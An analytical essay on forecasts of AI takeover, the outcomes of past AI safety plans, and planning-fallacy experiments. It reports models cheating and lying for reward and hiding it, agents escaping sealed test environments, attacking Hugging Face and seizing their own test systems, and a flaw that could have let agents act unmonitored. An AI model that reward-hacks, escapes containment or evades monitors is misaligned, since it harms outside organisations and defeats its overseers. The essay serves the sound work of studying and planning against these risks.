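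In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers do not slow down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the last two figures imply that superintelligence arriving that soon would lead to a takeover within the same year more than 30% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.33). Christiano thinks it "quite likely" that people would become unable to control the systems at some point during such a rapid advance.

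His reasons concern both the method and the people carrying it out. Training rewards models for high scores, and some have learned to cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. Christiano also doubts that a developer could safely stop halfway, because its security might be too weak to prevent the theft of a dangerous model and its managers might not notice in time that something was wrong. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He is judging each approach separately, so the odds for all of them together could be better.

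Christiano compares a takeover attempt to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents also gained control of the computers running their own test. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and lacked only the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. The newsletter writer Zvi shares much of his alarm, but writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that many people probably don't accept the step from a serious incident to one that escalates beyond recovery. For instance, an AI that seized control of its own scoring might have no further use for power, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage.

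### Other estimates for the present course

In a post on 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, according to Hindustan Times' *We really believe AI could kill all humans*.

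Hubinger stated the event and the deadline clearly but did not give a condition. His figure covers the whole world, including disasters that other companies might cause and futures in which governments step in, so it is not the chance that Anthropic's plan fails. That chance could be much higher, since a plan can fail without killing everyone and Hubinger's "more than" sets no upper limit.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that loss of control was more likely than not if companies and countries kept racing as they were. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar, and their work too complex for people to understand. He proposes a verified deal between the United States and China, also called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until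 around 2040.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, is more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give no percentage, but they write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that AI will surpass human ability, and that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals, which would very probably be the wrong ones. However, they believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe, so their pessimism, like Greenblatt's 75%, applies to a particular course of action.

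### Dalrymple's change of mind

By contrast, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. His new estimate applies even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. According to Transformer, he had found current models better aligned than he expected and was optimistic about using weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

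Other researchers have become more hopeful for related reasons. Models learn much about human values from the human writing they train on, which few people expected when the leading systems learned by playing games against themselves. Progress has also been gradual enough for developers to correct mistakes between models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. He thinks no single new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize a decisive advantage.

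Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence has to be to justify a revision as large as Dalrymple's. Using the midpoints of his two ranges, 45% and 6.5%, the odds of extinction fell from 0.82:1 to about 0.07:1, a factor of nearly 12. Good behaviour by current models would justify that alone only if it were about twelve times as likely in a world where AI turns out safe as in one where it ends in extinction. If it were twice as likely, 45% should have fallen only to 29%.

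Whether the evidence is this strong depends on how much we can learn about superhuman models from today's. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt reports that supervising AI with AI has worked better than he expected, but he expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. If they are right, we would see well-behaved models in 2026 whether or not superhuman models turn out to be hard to align, so the evidence supports a much smaller revision. Dalrymple's second reason, the promise of AI supervision, is also largely untested on superhuman systems.

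### Why the figures differ

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | AI takeover | Plan A | 7% |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | AI takeover | Plan E | 75% |
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Loss of control | The current race continues | Over 50% |
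| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | The fastest and easiest development | About 50% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Researchers disagree partly because they are estimating different events. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, because people might survive a takeover. A forecaster who believed that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, and who gave 10% for extinction by takeover, would have to give 20% for takeover. Even a single person's figures can vary with the wording. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years is reasonable, and also as putting "the existential threat" above 50%.

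The estimates also cover different periods. A 10% risk over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. Christiano's 10% for a single year would compound to about 65% if it continued for ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though he has not said that it would. Hubinger may expect most of the risk to fall in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, in which case yearly averages would be of little use.

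Different conditions explain much of the gap between Greenblatt's 7% and Christiano's 50%. Greenblatt's figure is for a decade of careful international work and Christiano's is for a rush, so the two may disagree less than it appears. Conditions can't explain why Dalrymple's figure is about 5–8% and Greenblatt's for Plan E is 75%, since both allow for little or no new alignment work. Dalrymple's figure covers a narrower event, which accounts for some of the difference, but most of it is probably a real disagreement about how hard alignment is.

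In the essay on alignment discussed earlier, evhub illustrates this kind of disagreement with a graph of difficulty levels by the researcher Chris Olah. Each person assigns a probability to each level, and their odds for a plan are an average across the levels, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose two researchers agree that a plan would fail 2% of the time if alignment is easy, 20% if it is moderately hard and 90% if it is very hard. One gives these levels probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and gets an overall chance of failure of 11%. The other gives them 20%, 40% and 40%, and gets 44%. They could discuss the plan at length without finding anything to disagree about, because they disagree only about how hard alignment is.

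New evidence would narrow the gap between researchers' estimates if they agreed on what each level of difficulty would look like. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that people often lack this kind of agreement about AI. Astronomers who disagree about the risk of a meteor strike accept the same physics, so new observations bring their estimates together. People who disagree about AI have different theories of what would cause a catastrophe, and may interpret the same event in opposite ways.

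The Hugging Face break-in is an example. Christiano sees it as most of a takeover attempt, while the Breakthrough Journal sees agents repeating tricks that training had rewarded, after OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and a huge computing budget, switched off its usual safeguards and confined them poorly. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including training's role, but differ on whether more capable agents would carry the same habits further. A planner could ask both sides to predict how the next generation of models will behave in a better-secured test.

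### Whether anyone can check the odds

Takeover odds are very hard to calibrate, and the rarity of the event is only part of the reason. Greenblatt's figures are for five different situations, at most one of which will come about, so at least four of the figures can never be checked. A figure that does apply can be checked against only one result, and if that result is a takeover, there may be nobody left to check it.

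A year without a takeover is also weak evidence about whose forecast is better. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of takeover this year and another gives 1%, the absence of a takeover favors the second by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so an observer should hardly change their opinion of either. A forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If developers don't slow down, a year without superintelligence would favor someone who gave it a 1% chance over Christiano by a factor of 1.5, and its arrival within the year would favor Christiano by a factor of 33.

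Zvi makes a similar point about predictions for 2027 in *AI #194*. If the year passes without a transformation, people who gave one a real chance should lose some credibility, but they should not be treated as refuted. But a forecaster who loses a little credibility every year for ten years has lost a lot, and a planner should keep a record that shows this.

Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked against what happened. Christiano says his most obvious past error was expecting much slower progress than there has been. Zvi thinks even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. Such errors matter a great deal for plans that take years. Someone who expected superintelligence in ten years and now expects it in two should lower the odds they give to any research programme that needs five.

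The same errors are much weaker evidence of whether a method will work once it is ready. Dalrymple also erred, but by being too pessimistic about alignment. A forecaster could easily underestimate both the speed of AI progress and the ease of aligning AI. Correcting the first error would raise the estimated risk and correcting the second would lower it, so a poor record on capabilities is no reason to raise every estimate of takeover. A planner does better to adjust the timing estimate, because there are results to learn from, and to keep a wide range for the chance that the method works.

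Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock is helping with to get more feedback. AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and use them to score the forecasts. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

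The AI forecasters disagree with Hubinger by more than the percentages suggest. His "more than 10%" chance that everyone is killed within a decade is at least twice their upper limit for a billion deaths, even though his event is rarer and his period is shorter. Good scores on smaller disasters would be some reason to trust the AI forecasters over him, but those disasters may have different causes. Accidents and cyberattacks would test forecasts of ordinary misuse and carelessness, while a takeover could depend on abilities that no system yet has. The AI forecasters could therefore be well calibrated on losses of a thousand lives and still be badly wrong about a takeover.

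### The case against using such odds

In a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers are sceptical of giving such odds at all. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. In their experience, a precise-looking probability can hide weak assumptions about how the catastrophe would happen, and new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. They want analysts to examine each route to disaster and find practical measures that would block it.

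They also object to measuring risk by the odds of extinction. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are not enough usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. A planner who worked only from extinction odds might give nuclear war too little attention. This criticism applies directly to Hubinger's and Dalrymple's figures, and less to Greenblatt's and Christiano's, which are for AI takeover, because a takeover need not kill anyone.

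The writers' argument from the behaviour of current AI is weaker. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in publicly sold models with reasonable safeguards, and they note that the well-known incidents all involved models in training or in stress tests. This is a good reason to think today's products are fairly safe, and Hubinger also rates the risk from present models as low. But his estimate, like most of the others, concerns far more capable systems, and the record of current products is only indirect evidence about those.

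AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more damaging criticism that readers trust a percentage because most of the percentages they meet come from a tested method, and estimates of extinction by AI do not. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them a better explanation than that an expert feels this way. The paper's two writers don't object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

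Christiano accepts the factual part of this. He says that his figures have no quantitative model or reference class behind them, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international politics, accepts such numbers as long as everyone reads them as degrees of confidence, not as lottery odds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, allows that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways to describe uncertainty that don't require a probability.

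A planner can also reply that choosing between plans takes less precision than the critics think. Suppose the true odds of takeover under every plan are half what Greenblatt estimates. His probability of 7% for Plan A then becomes 3.6%, and his 75% for Plan E becomes 60%. If the true odds are double his estimates, the probabilities become 13% and 86%. Plan A is far safer in every case, so an error of this kind would not change which of the two a government should prefer, though it might change how much the government should spend on it.

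The ranking might not hold if Greenblatt is wrong about why the plans differ. Plan A is safer only if ten years of cooperation gives researchers time to solve the problem. It would lose much of its advantage if some government secretly broke the agreement, or if no amount of research on weaker systems could prepare people for superintelligence. The Breakthrough Journal calls for analysts to examine claims like these about particular steps. Forecasters could answer much of its criticism by publishing, with each percentage, the steps that the estimate depends on most and how much it would change if one of them failed.

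## What became of earlier AI safety plans

Few AI safety plans have run long enough to have a result. The best documented include five that fell short between 2020 and 2026 and two sets of smaller goals that Anthropic largely met. They range from a four-year attempt to align superintelligence to an internal report on data retention, so a planner can learn more from how each one went than from how many succeeded.

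### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over four years.

People might be unable to judge the work of a superintelligent system, so the team planned to first align an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast computing power to scale up that researcher's work on superintelligence. To make this researcher trustworthy, the team would have AI help people evaluate difficult work. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

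OpenAI admitted that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It would count the problem as solved only when its evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. If the team fell short, OpenAI hoped the findings would help everyone plan accordingly. It also named assumptions that might stop holding, such as the assumption that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. These warnings all concerned the research, and OpenAI did not discuss what would happen if it stopped supporting the team.

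OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan, after Sutskever and Leike had announced their departures. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to the promised share. They said it received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

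The promise was hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until July 2026 without breaking the promise. A quarterly minimum would have exposed the shortfall within months.

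The team also depended heavily on Sutskever, who had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had the influence to get it computing power. Five of the sources said access got worse after that dispute, while one said it had been a problem from the start.

This was an implementation failure. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but did not get far enough to show whether its main idea worked. The case is therefore little evidence about how hard alignment is, and much better evidence that a research plan can lose its resources three years before its deadline. OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing the models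 it was developing much more than theories about future ones.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), had no deadline. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

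Anthropic planned to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in scale. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume training until the safeguards were in place. If a model had already reached the next level of danger, staff would lock down access to it and senior executives would consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

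Anthropic expected to loosen these rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards catastrophe. thezvi quotes a broader exception from the second version of the policy, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few small departures from it. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The reason was sensible, but the company had relaxed a requirement after missing it.

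The pledge never forced Anthropic to pause. The company activated its next level of safeguards in May 2025 and dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report, the board approved the change unanimously. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

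Anthropic assessed its policy's record in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post announcing the new version. It said the policy had led it to build better safeguards, including filters for content about chemical and biological weapons. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had started to require them.

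But Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to create agreement about how dangerous models were, and mostly they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly. And it might be impossible for one company to build the safeguards needed for the most capable models. The RAND Corporation had judged security against the strongest state attackers "currently not possible".

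In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, though it conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". GovAI describes a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous tests make this incentive worse, since even an honest analyst may come to favour the convenient interpretation.

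Several critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic presented it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger had called the conditions for pausing "very clear" and predicted a substantial chance that they would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which stood near 0% when thezvi wrote about it in April 2026. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, but thinks it has made trust and coordination harder.

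Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defends the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy, but agrees that people could easily get the impression that the company was committing itself irrevocably. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

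Anthropic's account describes mainly a theory failure, in which the company built the safeguards it had promised but rivals and governments didn't respond as it had hoped. Critics see an implementation failure, because they think Anthropic withdrew the pledge before keeping it had required much sacrifice. The evidence fits both accounts. Either way, a pledge to pause becomes harder to keep as competition grows, which may be when it matters most, and the company that had to make the sacrifice could also change the rule. An early advocate warned in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

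Anthropic replaced the pledge with its roadmap, its risk reports and a narrower promise to delay. thezvi objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. He has said he will publicly admit his mistake if the company ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic later moved a training stage from November to January, but this only partly tests his view because two months is a short pause.

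### Two research agendas that stalled

In 2017, researchers at MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's machine learning. From 2018 they kept most of their results private by default. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that this work had largely failed, in the sense that neither Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, nor its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. MIRI had no replacement ready and spent time looking for one. By 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities.

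This looks like a theory failure, since MIRI's researchers worked on the agenda for about three years without getting the results they needed. But because so much of the research was private, outsiders can't tell whether the idea was wrong or needed more time or different people. MIRI also had no public deadline or milestone, so the decision to stop rested on its leaders' judgment. They deserve credit for stopping and for saying plainly why, since a research group can easily continue for years on an agenda its leaders no longer believe in.

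In 2021, Redwood Research chose a more measurable goal, which was to build a filter for an AI story-writer that, as far as anyone could tell, never let through a passage in which somebody got hurt. Injury in fiction was a stand-in for catastrophe. If researchers could make a system avoid one loosely defined outcome almost perfectly, the same methods might work where a single mistake would be disastrous. Redwood used adversarial training, in which people look for passages that fool the filter and researchers retrain it on those passages.

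Adversarial training made the filter harder to fool. Afterward, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new mistake with a software tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But the filter was still far from never failing, and some of its remaining mistakes were egregious. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood reported that the training had not made mistakes on randomly chosen passages any rarer.

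Poor choices in Redwood's own training process could also explain the result, so Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work. A planner should therefore lower their estimate of the method's chances only a little. The clearer lesson is about self-assessment. Redwood added a note to its first public report admitting that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. The overstatement was easy to see because Redwood had set a demanding target in advance. Redwood later concentrated on AI control, the search for safeguards that work even if a model is trying to defeat them.

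### Sealed test environments in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both assumed that an AI agent in a closed test environment would stay there. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed a model "which autonomously escapes during internal use" as a risk. But the company thought models at its next safety level were unlikely to get past even simple safeguards meant to stop them stealing their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Escaping a test is a different task but requires some of the same skills. In 2026, agents from both companies escaped tests and got into the systems of real organisations, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

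OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The company planned to secure its research environments, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026).

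Despite the repairs, a research model exploited a configuration error in September, about a month after that announcement, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), this second pause ended on 1 October, and the models now train without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it also improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting agents down.

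During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. They exploited both set-up mistakes and previously unknown flaws in third-party software. The September escape began with a mistake, which points to a failure of implementation. But the theory that a correctly built environment will contain agents was also wrong, at least for agents this capable, because a perfect set-up would not have closed the unknown flaws.

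OpenAI's newer assurances also leave some room for doubt. The company said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a difficult one. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

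Two teams that search separately for flaws can roughly estimate how many remain by comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In a hypothetical example, one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, and the teams have found 14, so about 6 are left. If only one flaw were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 63 left to find. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Hidden flaws are usually harder to find, so the true total is probably higher. OpenAI and its reviewers could publish the overlap between their lists without describing any of the flaws.

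OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It has also set itself a December deadline for proposing how governments could support such access.

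### Goals that Anthropic met

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has a better record so far. Anthropic has closed five of the goals that it set in February 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
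| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Alignment tests and checks on training data | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met both of the goals in which it was highly confident, to within a day. The goals were modest, since it could meet the first by writing a report and the second by choosing projects and starting work on them. Meeting them shows that the company can organise its staff and keep to a date, but not that anyone is safer. The Superalignment team's managers failed to do the same with computing power. After the data-retention report, Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal because it was already running a major project on the subject, so outsiders will have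 to judge the report by what that project changes.

The security projects came closer to testing something real. In one, Anthropic built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from the approved weights, which would help reveal tampering. Anthropic now signs all its internal model traffic, and this has already caught one harmless glitch.

The other project tested how the company could work on isolated networks. The first forecast for this project may have been too pessimistic. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running finished models in isolation is easier than isolating a whole company, so the doubt in May may still prove correct. Even so, the prototypes are a reminder that planners can underestimate their own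 plans.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported another success, in an experiment on automated alignment research. It gave AI agents ten alignment failures to correct, and they mitigated all ten. The idea resembles the Superalignment team's plan to have AI do alignment research, so that work has continued at Anthropic, where Leike now leads a team. Even if the ten were a random sample of all alignment failures, the agents could still fail on up to 26% of them, at 95% confidence, and the sample wasn't random because Anthropic knew about each failure before the agents started. The Superalignment plan also depended on finding failures that people can't recognise, which a test that begins with known failures doesn't cover.

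### The commonest failure, and why there is no success rate

In these cases, plans most often failed because the planners didn't carry them out as written. OpenAI gave the Superalignment team too few resources and then closed it, Anthropic withdrew its pledge, and configuration errors weakened the test environments. Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended. Only MIRI's and Redwood's plans failed mainly because the method didn't produce the intended results, and poor choices in training may have contributed at Redwood. None of the five failed by finishing too late, but this is weak reassurance because the Superalignment team ended long before its July 2027 deadline.

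The plans also differed in how much they depended on other people and on nature. Anthropic usually delivered on plans that needed only its own staff and a few months. The plans that fell short needed a discovery, restraint from competitors, action by governments, or a barrier that would hold against a capable agent trying to breach it. A planner who cites a good record on the first kind of plan as evidence for a plan of the second kind is using the wrong reference class.

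Nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate from this record, because the same results give different rates depending on how one counts them. If the roadmap is one plan and the experiment with automated researchers is another, two of seven plans succeeded, or 29%. Counting the five closed roadmap goals separately, with the retired one as a failure, gives five successes out of eleven, or 45%. Counting each of the ten corrected alignment failures as well gives fourteen out of twenty, or 70%.

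The cases are also far from a fair sample. Journalists investigated Superalignment because its leaders resigned, and the test environments became famous because agents attacked another company. A research agenda that two people quietly dropped after six months would not appear here, nor would a safeguard that has worked unnoticed for years. Nobody knows whether the missing cases include more failures or more successes, so counting them could raise or lower the success rate.

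Finally, the planners mostly graded their own work. Anthropic judged that its policy framework met its policy goal and that it had "broadly achieved" its security projects. Redwood held itself to a strict standard and recorded a failure, although its filter had become twice as hard to fool. A more lenient group could have called the same result a success. To build a record that later planners could use, developers would have to write down what counts as success before they start and let somebody else check the result.

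## Experiments on how people predict their own plans

The record of AI safety plans is too short and uneven to show whether planners are systematically overconfident. Psychologists can study the question with everyday tasks, where it is possible to collect a hundred predictions, wait a few weeks and compare each one with the result.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named and described the planning fallacy. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error also occurs when people are penalized for underestimating.

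Their explanation was that planners take the inside view. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but with ten independent risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one setback is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). People don't sense how quickly small risks add up. Adding a margin for delays is rarely enough, because people start from their first estimate and adjust it too little. Kahneman and Tversky recommended taking the outside view instead.

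They also advised setting the forecast between the planner's impression of the project and the average for similar projects, and closer to the average when impressions have been a poor guide to results. If similar projects take twelve months and this one looks like it will take six, a planner whose impressions have usually been wrong should forecast something near twelve. But they acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested their procedures, and that some problems, such as predicting when researchers would find a cure for leukemia, have almost no similar cases.

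### Predicted and actual finishing dates

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies with university students. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted three submission dates: a best guess, one assuming everything went as well as it could, and one assuming everything went as badly as it could.

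| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Fewer than half of the students finished by even their worst-case date, so they had about an even chance of meeting it.

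The guesses were still informative, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77). The worst-case dates were less biased than the best guesses but no more accurate, because some of the worst-case dates were too late. Both missed by about 23 days on average.

The second study also tested calibration, using ordinary tasks that students meant to finish within a week. On average, students were 74% sure of finishing a school project by the date they gave, but 37% did. For jobs such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, they were 70% sure, but 43% finished in time. Buehler and colleagues told some students that their predictions would be checked for accuracy. These students were just as optimistic as the rest, so the optimism probably didn't come from a wish to impress the researchers.

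### Why people expect to finish early

Buehler and colleagues had 78 students speak their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a project. Plans for the project made up 71% of the thoughts, possible obstacles 3%, and past problems 1%. The students were 84% sure of their dates, and 44% met them. This fits the idea that people build a story in which the plan works and then believe it. The study doesn't show that thinking about the past would have helped, because too few students did so.

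In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise due in one or two weeks, and the computer secretly recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted a finish date. A second group, before predicting, recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished similar work. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the exercise if they followed their usual habits, and wrote a plausible account of how that could happen.

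| Before predicting, students | Days predicted | Days taken | Average error in days | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Recalled it and connected it to this exercise | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Recalling the past made no significant difference by itself. Students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish much earlier. Connecting the past to the present removed the average bias, but individual errors were as large as before, because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early. No group wrote an account without using its past record, so Buehler and colleagues couldn't tell whether the record or the account made the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a pre-mortem, which relies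 on the account alone, would remove the bias.

People may also treat past failures as exceptions. When students explained why they had once finished late, independent judges rated their reasons as more temporary, and more specific to that one project, than the reasons they gave for a friend's lateness. In the fourth study, students who finished late gave more temporary reasons than those who finished on time. These findings are suggestive, but the students' reasons may have been true. A family visit that disrupts someone's week, for example, is a temporary cause.

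A rival explanation is that people do consult the past but remember it wrongly. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, a review of optimism research, notes that whatever distorts people's memory of how long a task took tends to distort their predictions in the same way. It also says that correcting those memories is one of the few remedies that have made predictions more accurate as well as less biased. If this explanation is right, a written log of planned and actual dates would help more than an instruction to think about past projects.

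Motivation also seems to matter. According to *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2008), people misjudge their schedules more when they have an incentive to finish quickly, and less when they have an incentive to predict accurately. An AI developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to finish quickly, but it has an incentive to predict accurately only if somebody compares its forecasts with the results.

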